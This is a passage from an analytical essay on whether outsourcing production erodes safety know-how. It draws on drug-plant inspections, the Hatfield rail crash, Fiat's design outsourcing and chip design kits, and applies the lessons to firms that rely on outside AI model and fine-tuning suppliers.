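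Any loss of ability should also have been easy to find in Taiwan, because many of these firms had built their success on improving the manufacture of other companies' designs. The researchers add that Apple and Nvidia became technological leaders while moving away from manufacturing. Pisano and Shih had doubted that Apple's success would last.

The fall in patents is better established than this explanation of it. The estimate for process patents is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or three quarters as large as the estimated fall in product patents. Both versions of the study describe a shift from product to process innovation, but in the journal version's estimates that shift is only a fall in product patents with no significant change in process patents.

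A clear fall in process patents would not have shown whether firms had lost know-how either. In *Machines could not compete with Chinese labor*, Bena and Simintzi (2025) studied American multinationals after a 1999 agreement between the United States and China eased investment in China. Firms with Chinese operations cut their process innovation compared with similar multinationals that had none. Bena and Simintzi also explain this by incentives, since a company with access to cheap labour has less reason to invest in labour-saving machines. Because changed incentives can explain both fewer process patents in America and steady numbers in Taiwan, counting process patents is a poor way to detect lost know-how.

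The result for Taiwan also depends on the comparison. The fall is strong when the researchers compare the newly freed products with those that stayed banned, but it disappears when they compare them with products that firms had always been free to move. The researchers suggest that firms had already adjusted their research on those products. That is possible, but the goods that stayed banned included nuclear reactors and aircraft engine parts, which are odd products to compare with laptops. A separate comparison with Japanese and Korean firms is more reassuring. Taiwanese firms fell behind them after 2001 in the technologies that the new rules affected, although by 2011 the gap had shrunk by more than half and was no longer significant.

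The study's biggest limitation for AI is that the Taiwanese firms moved production to their own subsidiaries, so an engineer in Taipei who wanted to know why a batch of laptops had failed could ask a colleague. The study therefore tests the effect of distance, with ownership unchanged. In AI, production is often split between separate firms that are near each other. A start-up in San Francisco may rent its model from a laboratory across town, where a contract and trade secrets are bigger obstacles than distance. If know-how spreads mainly when people change jobs locally, as Pisano and Shih argue, a good deal of it may still pass between such firms.

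Some firms keep producing at home after they offshore. *Heterogeneous Globalization*, by Bernard, Fort and colleagues, found that Danish firms continued to make some of the goods they had moved to low-wage countries. The versions they made at home became more expensive, and they shifted staff from production into innovation and technology jobs. An AI company could do something similar by fine-tuning its most sensitive product itself and buying the rest.

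### What patents leave out

Patents describe inventions that somebody thought worth protecting, so they would not include the skill that the laser workers failed to teach in two weeks, or an engineer's memory of which step usually causes a certain fault. The number of patents a firm files therefore does not reliably show how much of this safety know-how it has. Taiwanese laptop patents dropped, but the firms may know as much as ever about how laptops fail. Studies of drug plants use inspection records, which come closer to measuring safety.

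Still, the two explanations lead to different predictions about an AI firm that stops doing a layer itself. The company in the worked example hands the fine-tuning of its customer-service assistant to a supplier. If only its incentives have changed, it moves its engineers to other projects and does less research on fine-tuning, but they can still do the work. If the supplier doubled its price, the company could take fine-tuning back within a few months and soon produce models as reliable as before. If the company has lost the ability, it will probably have accepted faulty models from the supplier that its engineers would once have rejected. When it tries to take fine-tuning back, a bigger budget will not help much at first. It will repeat mistakes it had once learned to avoid, and it may have to hire people from the supplier.

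The company could test whether it has lost know-how without taking the work back. It could plant known faults in a model and compare how many its own staff find with how many the supplier's staff find, and with its own record from before the handover. This would measure safety know-how much better than a count of patents or research papers.

Both explanations may be right at different times. Incentives change first, which moves the work elsewhere, and the company's know-how then declines. In the worked example, where the company retains 90% of its stock of know-how from month to month, it would have 77% of the original stock after three months but only 22% after two years. If it returned to fine-tuning early, only its incentives would seem to have changed, whereas if it returned late, it would seem to have lost ability.

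The right remedy depends on whether the company was unable to find the fault or had no reason to look, although this makes no difference to a user whom the assistant has misinformed. Making the company liable for such failures could put capable engineers back to work on them, but if those engineers have left, the inspections would be done by people who do not know what to look for.

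## Whether separating design from production makes products less safe

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects the plants that make medicines for Americans and keeps a record of each visit. If inspectors find problems, they give the plant a written list. The FDA then decides either that no action is needed, that the plant should fix minor problems voluntarily, or that it must fix serious ones under threat of sanctions.

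Researchers use these outcomes to estimate a plant's quality risk, meaning its tendency to depart from the procedures that keep its products safe. Quality risk is only an indirect measure of safety know-how, because staff can follow a procedure without understanding its purpose, and experts can be careless about procedures.

### Plants with the same owner

In *Quality Risk in Offshore Manufacturing*, Gray, Leiblein and Roth (2011) compared drug plants on the US mainland with plants in Puerto Rico, a mainly Spanish-speaking US territory that then produced 16 of the country's top 20 drugs. According to Fierce Pharma's *Study finds quality risk gap between U.S., Puerto Rico plants*, they matched 30 Puerto Rican plants owned by 16 American companies with similar mainland plants owned by the same companies. With help from a panel of experts, they used FDA inspections from 1994 to 2007 to score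 each plant.

The Puerto Rican plants had the higher quality risk, but the difference in danger to patients was small. John Gray of Ohio State University told Fierce Pharma that the chance of getting a bad drug was very low in both places.

Each pair of plants had one owner, so the study, like the Taiwan study, tests the effect of changing location, not of handing production to another firm. But physical distance does not seem to be the cause. Medical Xpress (2011) reported that quality was unrelated to a plant's distance from headquarters, the education of the local population or the number of similar plants nearby. The researchers concluded that headquarters had trouble passing on knowledge across a cultural divide, mainly one of language.

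Gray and colleagues reached this explanation by ruling out others, so it is less certain than the difference it explains. They also list inexperienced workers and poor infrastructure among the hazards of producing offshore. If they are right about language, though, the result is a reason to doubt that documents can carry safety know-how. These companies wanted their offshore plants to copy the ones at home, and they had no trade secrets to keep from their own staff.

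### Research next to the factory

In a second study, *Colocation Still Matters*, Gray, Enno Siemsen and Gurneeta Vasudeva looked at American drug plants over the same years. They asked whether plants that shared a site with research and development had better conformance quality, meaning they more reliably made products without defects. The opposite was also plausible, because when one site does both jobs, neither might get full attention.

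On average, the shared sites did better. The advantage was greatest for plants that belonged to large firms and whose processes relied heavily on tacit knowledge. It lasted throughout the period from 1994 to 2007, even though communication technology improved greatly in those years.

Companies may put their laboratories beside plants that are already well run, which would produce the same average result without any exchange of knowledge. That would not so easily explain why the advantage was larger for processes that relied more on tacit knowledge, because good general management should help with simple processes too. This pattern makes the study the best evidence from drug manufacturing that people lose useful knowledge when they can no longer walk over to the production line.

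The researchers also interviewed four senior executives who had worked under both arrangements, and all four strongly preferred a shared site. The Carlson School of Management (2012) quotes one as saying that teams at a shared site "learned to troubleshoot faster" and could stop a situation from getting out of control. The same executive recalled that people at a company with separate sites watched the numbers more and lost the habit of solving problems together.

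Mike Hess, a research executive at the medical device maker Medtronic, found the result intuitive but pointed out that such interviews reflect recent personal experience. He added that researchers also need to be close to marketing, clinical and regulatory staff, and that all these groups cannot share one building. He proposed keeping a small research team inside the factory to make designs easy to manufacture, and doing the earlier research elsewhere. An AI laboratory could copy this by placing a few of its engineers with a large customer.

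The study covers separation within a firm. Gray expected outsourcing to be worse, because separate firms worry about intellectual property, lack shared goals and trust each other less.

### Plants that work for other firms

Gray, Roth and Tomlin tested that expectation in *Contract manufacturing and quality risk*. They compared contract manufacturers, which make drugs to another firm's specifications, with plants that make their own firm's drugs. The sample was 152 plants, and quality risk was again measured using FDA inspections.

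They had predicted that contractors would have the higher risk on average, but found only moderate evidence for it. The evidence was strong among plants with little production experience, and the difference shrank as contractors gained experience. Stricter regulation also appeared to reduce risk more at contractors than at firms' own plants.

This pattern roughly matches the equation for learning and forgetting. In the worked example, a new supplier starting with five clients knows more by the end of its third month than any of them did before the handover, if every lesson applies to all five. A supplier with only one client never learns as much as that client knew before the handover. A customer is therefore most at risk just after the handover, and may stay at risk if the supplier remains small.

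The comparison covers only some of the harm that separating design from production can do. Inspectors at a contractor's plant would not learn that its client had lost the ability to judge the work. They might also miss a fault in the specification that a process engineer working for the drug's designer might have questioned.

### Generic drugs from India

Generic drugs are copies that other manufacturers may sell once the original loses its legal protection. They have the same design as the original, but each manufacturer develops its own way of making them. In *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025) asked whether the place of manufacture affects patients.

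The FDA does not disclose which plant makes which drug, so the team worked it out from a database of drug labels. They matched drugs with the same active ingredient, form (such as a tablet) and route into the body. Rheumatology Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks* puts the total at 2,443 drugs, with 1,284 from emerging economies (93% of them from India) and 1,159 from advanced economies. For each drug, the team counted reports to the FDA of severe adverse events, including hospitalisation, disability and death.

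Drugs made in India had 54% more adverse event reports than equivalent drugs made in the United States, according to the Kelley School of Business, after the researchers allowed for the volume sold and other factors. This is a relative figure, so it doesn't show how likely a patient is to be harmed, and an adverse event report doesn't prove that the drug caused the illness. George Ball, one of the researchers, argued in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (2025) that random errors in the reports would hide a difference between countries, not create one. That is correct as long as the errors are random. If Indian-made versions went more often to sicker patients, for example, matching equivalent drugs would not remove the bias.

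The Association for Accessible Medicines maintains in *Generic Drugs* that generics meet the same high standards wherever companies make them. It represents the manufacturers, so it has an interest in the answer, but it can cite the FDA's judgement that the American drug supply is among the safest in the world. That judgement and the 54% figure can both be true if severe events are rare.

Even if the difference is real, it is little evidence about the effect of separating design from production, because a generic manufacturer in Ohio copies another firm's design just as one in Hyderabad does. The study compares places, which differ in two other ways that might explain the result.

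One explanation is price pressure. Older generics account for the whole difference. Competition drives their prices down year after year, and neither pharmacists nor patients can tell a well-made copy from a poor one, so Ball thinks manufacturers save on staff, equipment, materials and location. In an experiment by Ball and colleagues, consumers and pharmacists preferred a drug from India or China with a five-star quality rating to an American or Canadian one with three stars, which suggests they would choose better-made drugs if they could identify them.

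The age of the drugs also suggests that lack of know-how is not the main cause. Inexperience should do the most harm soon after production starts, as it did in the car plant, but here the harm appears in products that manufacturers have had years to learn about. Production may have since moved to a new plant, but cost-cutting is the simpler explanation.

The other difference is that the FDA usually inspects American plants with little or no warning but has given Indian plants weeks or months of notice. During a recent trial, it visited some Indian plants unannounced. Ball and colleagues compared these visits with earlier, announced inspections of the same plants and found that the odds of the worst outcome were about three and a half times as high. If 10% of announced inspections ended that way, about 28% of unannounced ones would. The comparison could be misleading if the FDA picked plants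 it suspected of getting worse.

A manager who tidies up before an inspection must know what the inspector would object to. So people in at least some of these plants probably understood the problems but didn't address them until an inspection was coming.

### The Hatfield rail crash

Some British railway engineers were in a similar position in 2000. They knew a rail was dangerous, but it stayed in use. On 17 October it shattered under a London to Leeds express travelling at 115 mph just south of Hatfield. A 35-metre length of the rail broke into over 300 pieces, and the train derailed, killing four people and injuring more than 70.

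British Rail, the national operator, was once responsible for both trains and track. In *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*, Roger Kemp, an engineer who later taught at Lancaster University, describes how the government divided the system. In 1994 the track passed to a new company, Railtrack, which used contractors to maintain it. Leasing companies bought the trains and rented them to train operators that had won franchises. Balfour Beatty was the maintenance contractor around Hatfield.

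The rail failed from rolling contact fatigue. Each passing wheel presses on a small patch of steel and drags along it, especially in a curve or when the train brakes or accelerates. After many wheels have passed, hairline cracks appear at the surface. They grow slowly through the hardened outer layer, then turn and spread quickly through the core. How soon this happens depends on the steel, the track, and the weight, wheels and suspension of the trains. Railtrack was responsible for the steel and the track but not for the trains.

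Grease on the wheel flanges reduces wear and some of the strain. Kemp writes that privatisation left it unclear whether the train operator or the track owner was responsible for the greasing equipment. After the crash, much of it turned out not to be working.

#### Who knew about the cracks

British Rail's research centre had studied this kind of fatigue in the 1970s. In December 1999 a letter, later shown to the official inquiry, warned that Railtrack's specification did not adequately guard against it. Early in 2000 Railtrack's engineers reviewed the whole East Coast Main Line. They gave the curve where the train would crash one of the highest priorities for repair, according to North Mymms History Project's *The 'Welham Green curve'* (2023), a local account that draws on Adrian Gray's book about accidents on the line.

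The engineers moved the rail replacement forward from May to April, and the new rails arrived on 28 April. Then a job at Hatfield overran, the replacement was delayed, and people began to discuss doing it the following year. The new rails lay beside the cracked ones for almost six months. At the trial in 2005, the prosecution said somebody had identified the faulty rail 21 months before the crash.

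Balfour Beatty's staff inspected the track every week, the last time only days before the accident. They often did so from the side of the line, where they had a poor view of the rail, because on that curve they could see an approaching express for only about four seconds before it reached them. Railtrack also used ultrasound, but the Health and Safety Executive, the safety regulator, found that nobody seemed to have developed the technique for this type of crack, BreakingNews.ie reported. The regulator was also worried about track quality and broken rails, and had written to Railtrack's chief executive about them in June 2000, according to The Independent.

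#### Why they did not act on it

According to the Health and Safety Commission's *RECOMMENDATIONS BY THE HATFIELD INVESTIGATION BOARD* (2002), the direct cause was that a train ran at the permitted speed over a rail already known to be in poor condition. Railtrack should have replaced the rail or slowed the trains.

Slowing the trains would have cost almost nothing in materials, but it would have caused delays, and reducing delays was Railtrack's most important target. The North Mymms History Project's account describes a marked reluctance to impose speed limits. The Board asked Railtrack to specify who was responsible for imposing them on badly worn track, which suggests that this had been unclear.

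Several of the Board's other recommendations concern the boundary between Railtrack and its contractors. It wanted Railtrack to:

- remove any incentives in its contracts that discouraged proper maintenance
- gain access to basic facts such as the number of track defects, and keep them when it changed contractors
- judge contractors by observing their work and its results
- tell contractors about urgent safety matters without first going through a lengthy contract amendment.

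A recommendation is weaker evidence than a finding, and the Board did not say how much each of these weaknesses contributed to the crash. Still, they fairly describe what a customer loses when it relies mainly on other companies for knowledge of its own track.

Railtrack had also lost people who could have interpreted the facts. It had passed much of British Rail's engineering knowledge to contractors. According to the final official report, which Kemp quotes, a manager responsible for quality standards in the area told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety". The manager's job description required excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety. Another manager, in charge of compliance and engineering, could not follow technical discussions of track work.

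Before the crash, Railtrack had been too slow to limit speeds on a rail that its engineers had singled out. Afterwards, it did not know which other rails might be about to break, so it imposed more than 1,800 emergency speed restrictions across almost the entire network.

#### How much of this was due to the split

The official inquiry concluded in 2006 that Balfour Beatty had failed to manage inspection and maintenance effectively, and that Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty. Courts fined both companies, though Building reported that Balfour Beatty's fine later fell from £10 million to £7.5 million. The judge dismissed the manslaughter charges against individual managers.

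Kemp thinks this verdict missed the larger cause. In 250 pages, the inquiry hardly discussed how the railway had reached a point where normal running cracked its rails. Train and track engineers had once worked together to find the least bad compromise between their needs. The strict commercial arrangements ended that, and no organisation below the government's transport department could see the whole problem. Kemp had a stake in the matter because he had been engineering director of the company that built the train's locomotive and, at the time of the crash, was safety director of a large train manufacturer in Britain.

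Kemp nevertheless gives good evidence that privatisation was not the only cause. British Rail had managed the contact between wheel and rail poorly even when it controlled both, and had never mentioned this kind of fatigue in its specifications for new trains. The coaches in the accident, designed in British Rail's time, had suspensions more than twice as stiff as the previous generation's, which made cracking more likely. Airlines, airports and air traffic control belong to many separate organisations, yet flying is very safe. Money also mattered. Railtrack's successor, Network Rail, replaced and ground rails more intensively than either predecessor, with a 200% increase in subsidy.

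The Hatfield crash therefore involved some atrophy at Railtrack and some fragmentation between the people who understood trains and the people who understood track. Neither explains why the rail was still in place in October. The engineers had already agreed by the summer of 2000 that it had to be replaced, so bringing them together would not have changed that judgement. They probably could not have said how long the rail would last, since the Board later called for research into when such cracks turn downwards. A company with more engineering judgement among its senior managers might have slowed the trains because of that uncertainty.

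An AI company could find itself in the same position. Its engineers might know that a model handles drug doses badly and have a replacement ready, but keep the old model running because switching would interrupt customers' service. Somebody would need the authority to restrict the product and enough understanding of the fault to do so in time. Better reporting between firms would not help much. This argument rests on a single accident, with no similar undivided railway for comparison, so it can show how dividing work may contribute to harm but not how often it does.

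### Distance, ownership and regulation

The table sorts the evidence by what changed in each comparison.

| Evidence | What differed | What stayed the same | Cause it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rican and mainland plants, Gray and colleagues | Location, language and culture | Owner and regulator | Distance, in the cultural sense |
| Shared and separate sites, *Colocation Still Matters* | Whether research was on the plant's site | Research and production in one firm | Distance, in the physical sense |
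| Contractors and firms' own plants, Gray and colleagues | Whose product the plant makes | Regulator | Ownership, and how regulation alters its effect |
| Indian and American generics, Noh and colleagues | Country, inspection regime and probably costs | Design of the drug | Regulation and price, hard to separate from place |
| Announced and unannounced visits in India, Ball | Advance notice | Plant | Regulation |
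| Hatfield | Ownership of track, maintenance and trains, before and after privatisation | Country | Ownership, mixed with money and targets |

The findings on distance apply most directly to AI companies that spread one team across several countries, or that separate the people who train a model from those who see it fail. They apply less to a start-up that rents a model from a laboratory in the same city.

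The evidence on ownership, which matters most for a divided AI supply chain, consists of one statistical study and one accident. Neither suggests that a boundary between firms is dangerous in itself. The contractors with the worst records in the study were the inexperienced ones, and in the accident Railtrack, the customer, had given away much of the knowledge it needed to supervise its supplier. Many firms that adapt AI models are young, and each new model makes part of their experience obsolete, so they may stay in the risky early stage longer than a drug contractor does. That inference is reasonable, but none of these studies measured anything like it.

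Regulation may explain why the difference between contractors and other drug plants was so modest. The FDA regulated every plant in that study, and its inspectors could notice a contractor's mistakes even when the client no longer could. A company that buys fine-tuning from a supplier seldom has such an inspector. If it cannot judge the work itself, the gap between an inexperienced supplier and an in-house team could well be wider in AI than in drugs.

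## What a firm must know about parts it does not make

A company with no outside inspector must judge its suppliers' work itself, and it cannot determine whether the product is safe by testing each part separately. How well a small car protects its driver in a crash depends on the seat belts, airbags and seats, but also on the chassis, the engine and the size of the bonnet. Each of these can meet its specification and the combination can still injure someone. The same could be true of the model and the fine-tuning data behind the hospital's software.

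Somebody therefore has to understand how the parts affect each other, usually the integrator, the firm that combines parts made by others and is responsible for the whole product.

### Components and architecture

*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that a company needs to develop a product: component knowledge, which covers the parts and the ideas behind them, and architectural knowledge, which covers how the parts fit and work together. The paper's example is a company that makes large ceiling fans and knows all about blades, motors and controls. It can use much the same parts to make portable fans, but the motor now sits in the room next to the blade, in a small, light housing, and the parts affect each other in ways that didn't matter on the ceiling.

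Established companies can be slow to cope with such a change. Xerox had invented the core technology of the plain-paper copier, but when competitors brought out smaller and more reliable copiers in the mid-1970s, it took almost eight years to produce a competitive one and lost half its market share. Henderson and Clark argue that once an industry settles on a design, companies stop studying other ways to put the parts together. Their knowledge of the architecture becomes part of their routines, such as who talks to whom and which information engineers look at, and nobody thinks to question it.

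Safety tests can become routine in the same way. A team that has tested a language model as a chatbot for years might keep the same tests after connecting it to a hospital's prescribing system. The model would be unchanged, but it could now fail in ways the tests were not designed to catch.

Henderson and Clark wrote about products that a single organisation designs and makes. *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm* (Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt, 2001), a study of aircraft engine control systems, concluded that when several firms share the work, the integrator needs to know more than it makes. Specialising in architecture and leaving the components to suppliers is not enough, because the technologies in a product advance at different speeds, which throws the parts out of balance, and because parts interact in ways that nobody predicted.

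### Fiat hands over the design of its cars

Fiat tried to manage with architectural knowledge alone. *How to avoid innovation competence loss in R&D outsourcing* (Zirpoli and Becker, 2017) describes the attempt, based on 79 interviews with managers and engineers at 19 companies between 1997 and 2008. From 1996 Fiat gave its suppliers a rapidly growing share of design work, and by the end of the decade they engineered up to 85% of the components in a new model, measured by value. They designed whole systems, including the dashboard, the brakes, and the seat belts and airbags. Fiat kept the engine, the overall architecture and most of the assembly. It hoped to spend less on research facilities and to use its suppliers' knowledge, especially of electronics.

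Fiat's plan relied on modularity, a design in which parts interact only through specified interfaces, so that different firms can make them separately. Much of the management literature recommended this at the time, but electronics was making cars less modular. Becker and Zirpoli (2011), in *Beyond product architecture*, give the exhaust system as an example. Engineers used to design the engine first and the exhaust afterwards, and a supplier could independently perfect the catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust gases. Then carmakers added oxygen sensors and software that adjusted the fuel supply according to the sensors' readings. The engine, sensors, software and converter now formed a loop, and engineers had to understand all of it to design any part well.

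Fiat's project engineers no longer knew enough about the components to give suppliers precise and complete specifications. The director in charge of integration told the researchers in 2006 that "you cannot integrate the performance of components you know very little about". As a result of the poor specifications, parts often did not perform as intended in the car. The suppliers then had to redesign them while Fiat negotiated over the cost, and the launch was delayed. In other cases Fiat asked for better components than the car required.

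Fiat and its suppliers fixed most of these problems before the cars went on sale. The case is therefore good evidence that an integrator can lose the ability to specify and judge parts, but not that Fiat's customers drove more dangerous cars. Fixing the problems in time depended on long testing before each launch. A company whose supplier replaces the model behind its product at a few weeks' notice has much less time to discover that the new model works badly with the rest of the product.

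Fiat's two research centres still employed people who understood the components in depth, and suppliers' engineers worked in joint teams at Fiat's own sites. This nearly brought all the experts together, which should have been enough if Fiat's know-how was only fragmented. Becker and Zirpoli think this arrangement failed because the knowledge a project needs is tacit and very specific. Knowing how a board computer works is different from guiding the supplier who has to fit one into a particular car. They also found that engineers who are busy managing a project learn little from the specialists working beside them.

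Economists would say that the project teams lacked absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use outside knowledge, which depends on what a firm already knows. A firm whose know-how has weakened from disuse may be unable to repair fragmentation because its staff cannot follow what the supplier's engineers tell them.

Fiat's weak relationships with its suppliers may also have contributed. Becker and Zirpoli noted in an earlier paper, *Organising new product development*, that Fiat owned no significant stakes in its most capable suppliers and had no long tradition of cooperating with them. Carmakers elsewhere often had one or the other, which helped them keep control of the knowledge they outsourced.

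### Fiat's remedy

By 2004 Fiat was close to bankruptcy. Its managers wanted to bring the lost skills back in-house, but one said they had "no money and no time". They still hired some specialists, and the outsourced share of design work on new systems fell from 85% to about 50%. To decide what its few engineers should work on, Fiat ranked each component by how much it affected the qualities customers valued most and how strongly it depended on the rest of the car.

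| | Smaller effect on what customers value | Larger effect on what customers value |
|---|---|---|
| Depends little on other parts | Supplier designs it from broad specifications (air conditioning) | Supplier designs it from very detailed specifications (brakes) |
| Depends heavily on other parts | Fiat and the supplier design it together, and the supplier holds the detailed knowledge (safety system) | Fiat designs it (suspension and handling) |

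The safety system's place in this table is a little worrying. Fiat counted safety among the qualities that customers cared about, yet it left detailed knowledge of the safety system to a supplier and kept detailed knowledge of the suspension for itself. Customers notice a car's handling every day, but most never find out how well its airbags work. An AI company that ranked its work this way might keep control of its assistant's tone and leave rare but harmful errors to another firm. To retain safety know-how, it would need a separate criterion, such as how much damage a fault could do.

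Even with this ranking, Fiat had too few engineers to design the key systems of every new car. From 2005 it alternated between two kinds of project. In each market segment, its own engineers worked closely with suppliers to design all the most important systems of one model, which Fiat called the template. Some contracts paid suppliers specifically to teach Fiat's staff. Later models in the segment reused the template's solutions, scaled up or down, and Fiat could leave all the development of these derivative models to an outside engineering company. Because Fiat's engineers had designed the template, they could tell that company precisely what they wanted and judge what it delivered.

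Development times fell from 26 months to 18 on some projects and 15 on others. Zirpoli and Becker attribute the improvement partly to learning and partly to the reuse of parts, but the case cannot show how much each contributed. In one of their examples, the Fiat Bravo took eight months less than the Stilo, the model it was based on. The Stilo came out in 2001, when outsourcing was at its most extreme and four years before the new system, so the time saved on the Bravo can hardly have come from what Fiat's engineers learned by designing the Stilo themselves. Computer simulation also helped, as the number of prototypes per new car dropped from 215 to 24 in ten years.

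Alternating also works only if know-how lasts from one in-house project to the next. Suppose the company that outsourced its fine-tuning took the work back for one year in every three. If it retained 90% of its know-how each month, as in the worked example, its stock would rise from 60 to about 304 during the first in-house year and fall to about 80 over the next two, so the company would spend much of its time nearly as ignorant as before.

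Zirpoli and Becker also warn that derivative models inherit solutions that may be out of date. They expect this to be worst in industries where technology ages quickly, as it does in AI. An AI company with several products could always fine-tune one of them itself and leave the others to suppliers. Its engineers would then stay in practice and work with each new generation of models as it arrived.

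### What Toyota kept

Toyota depends on suppliers too, and many carmakers have imitated its joint teams and long partnerships. Zirpoli and Becker argue that these imitators missed that Toyota never came to depend on suppliers for its knowledge of key components. It kept designing tools and equipment itself, and developed some component technology in-house.

Electronics, which caused Fiat so much trouble, shows the difference. Toyota bought many electronic parts from Denso but invested in learning the technology anyway. Toyota engineers told the researchers Ahmadjian and Lincoln that, before this investment, staff had sometimes asked Denso "silly or naive questions", and that discussions improved as they learned. Kapoor and Adner (2012) quote this account in *What Firms Make vs. What They Know*. The engineers had an interest in praising their employer's investment, but they were also admitting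 to earlier ignorance, which makes the account more believable.

Toyota's approach is expensive because the company pays for expertise that its suppliers already have. Fiat could not afford it in 2004. Most small firms that build products on other companies' AI models could not afford it either.

### Problems that specialists solve better

The car industry may make specialisation look worse than it is. Macher (2006), in *Technological Development and the Boundaries of the Firm*, compared integrated firms, which design and make chips, with specialists, which make chips for others. According to Foss (2006), in a blog post of the same title, the study looked at how quickly and how well firms solved problems. Integrated firms did better on complex, ill-structured problems, where engineers do not know at the start which factors matter, while specialists did better on simple, well-structured ones.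 Economies of scale and scope also made a difference.

Tracing faults in the American lasers was an ill-structured problem. AI companies have both well-structured and ill-structured problems. A supplier can probably teach a shop's assistant the correct refund period more cheaply and reliably than the shop could, because the right answer is known and easy to test. It is much harder to find out why the assistant gives in when a customer insists on a false claim. The cause might lie in pretraining, fine-tuning, the shop's instructions or some combination of these, and a supplier that sees only one of them would have difficulty finding it.

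Kapoor and Adner asked whether a firm can make up for not producing a part by knowing a lot about it, which is closer to the integrator's problem. They studied all 36 firms that sold memory chips on the open market between 1974 and 2005, a period with 12 new generations of chip. These firms printed circuits on silicon by shining light through a mask, which carries the circuit pattern, onto a light-sensitive chemical called resist. Some firms made their own masks and others bought them, but none made its own resist. Kapoor and Adner measured what each firm knew about masks and resist by counting its recent patents on them.

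They also asked industry experts to help them classify each generation, using Henderson and Clark's distinction between improving parts that still work together as before and changing how the parts work together. An example of the second kind is when the industry began to scan an image across the silicon wafer instead of exposing all of it at once.

When only the parts had changed, firms that made their own masks brought a new generation to market about seven and a half months earlier than firms that bought them, according to the 2009 version of the study. When the relationship between the parts had changed too, the lead was 15 months. For a firm that bought its masks but whose knowledge of masks and resist was one standard deviation above average, the lag shrank to about three months in the first case and eight in the second.

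These figures correct for firms choosing whether to make their own masks, but the correction depends on an assumption about mask suppliers that is hard to test. Being late to market is also different from selling an unsafe product. Still, the pattern fits Fiat's experience. An outsourcing firm suffers most when the parts start to interact differently, and knowledge of a component helps but does not fully replace making it.

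Kapoor and Adner measured knowledge by patents, and a firm that patents improvements to masks must have people doing research on masks, even if it buys every mask it uses. Their result therefore suggests that a limited amount of hands-on work can replace a good part of full production, which was also the idea behind Fiat's templates. It is not evidence that a firm can keep its knowledge by reading suppliers' reports.

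### How chip designers and factories work apart

Chip design is the best case for specialisation. Designers such as Nvidia can leave manufacturing to others because the factory gives them a process design kit, a set of files describing what its production process can do.

The factory first makes sample devices, such as transistors, and measures how they behave. It turns the measurements into models that designers can use to simulate circuits. It also sets physical limits on the layout, such as how close together two wires may run. These models and limits were the minimum that designers without a factory needed, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Process Design Kit*. Before sending a design off, designers use software to check that the layout contains the circuit they intended. According to Shaji's *Understanding the PDK Generation Process* (2026), manufacturers release a kit for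 each generation of their technology, and a full kit also includes data on the unwanted electrical effects of the wiring and on ready-made blocks of memory and logic.

In the 1970s chipmakers designed and manufactured their own products, and each firm's design files worked only with its own process. *Interfaces, Modularity and Ecosystem Emergence* (Kuan and West, 2020) traces the interface between design and manufacturing to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which wanted chips to improve faster and disliked depending on a few large suppliers. DARPA paid for research at Caltech that separated design from fabrication, and further public money led to a textbook and university courses. In 1981 a DARPA-funded service called MOSIS began having chips made for students, researchers and small companies from their own designs, without tying them to one manufacturer. By the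 late 1980s, some factories made chips only for other firms. The established chipmakers had little reason to create such an interface, since it would help new competitors.

Kuan and West also cite Colfer and Baldwin's review of 142 studies, which concluded that dividing work along modular lines is most common and efficient where technology changes slowly. Chips are an exception, since few technologies have changed faster. The division probably works for chips because the factory measures its process again for each generation and issues a new kit, so the interface changes along with the technology. Software can also catch many mistakes before anyone pays for manufacturing. Fiat's suppliers had no such file, and a vague specification could go unnoticed until the parts were in the car.

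Even in the chip industry, documents do not convey everything engineers need to know. Monteverde (1995), in *Technical Dialog as an Incentive for Vertical Integration in the Semiconductor Industry*, proposed that the more designers and production engineers need to talk informally, the more efficient it is to employ them in the same company. The most advanced processes also seem to require more from the process design kit. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Process Design Kits*, a post for the design-software company Synopsys, says the kit's role in these processes has grown from supplying the basics to coordinating design, analysis and preparation for manufacturing. Synopsys was promoting its work with Intel, but it is plausible that devices approaching the size of atoms are harder to describe in a few rules.

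### Specification and practice

At any boundary between firms in AI production, how well is the interface specified, and does the integrator still practise the work it has handed to the other firm?

An interface is well specified for safety if the supplier states the properties that matter in a form the buyer can check, and updates the statement when its part changes. Design kits come close to this. A company that rents a language model also gets an interface, which specifies things like the request format and maximum text length, and the company's software can check these instantly. But no document can specify how often the model will leave out a drug dose mentioned in a long consultation, because that depends partly on the company's own instructions and data. The developer may publish test results, which help, but they measure the model's performance only under the developer's conditions.

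An integrator does not have to make every part, but some of its engineers should have recently done the kind of work they judge. A company that buys fine-tuning could have them train a small model each quarter or trace a fault with the supplier. These engineers also have to work on the product itself. At Fiat, for example, project teams got little help from the experts in its research centres.

An integrator needs less hands-on experience with a part when the interface to it is well specified. A chip designer with a good design kit, for example, doesn't need a factory. Toyota could work with less complete specifications because its engineers understood the parts. Fiat in the late 1990s and Railtrack before the Hatfield crash had neither good specifications nor that understanding.

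The answers can also change after a firm signs its contracts. Outsourcing looked reasonable to Fiat when it believed its cars were modular. Electronics then made the parts depend more on each other, while Fiat's project engineers were giving up the design work that would have shown them how the parts affected each other.

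## Chips and cloud: who learns about faults in the computing

A designer can learn from a process design kit how a working chip will behave, but not when a particular chip will start to make calculation errors. Someone has to learn that by observing machines in use. The hardest faults to learn about cause silent data corruption, in which the hardware gives a wrong result without any error signal. Most of what engineers know about these faults comes from training large models, when thousands of chips work on one calculation for weeks.

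### How a wrong number gets into a model

Some chips leave the factory with a defect, and others develop one through use. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked defective GPUs (graphics processors, on which most AI models run) in the clusters of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Tests before deployment caught only 25% of the faults, while 40% appeared about a year later. The manufacturer attributed the later faults to gradual changes in the circuits' electrical resistance caused by heavy computing.

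A defective chip can return a wrong number without reporting an error, because error-correcting codes protect data in memory but do not check arithmetic. One defective chip may get a calculation wrong every time, and another only once in a hundred million attempts. Many fail only on certain operations or ranges of numbers.

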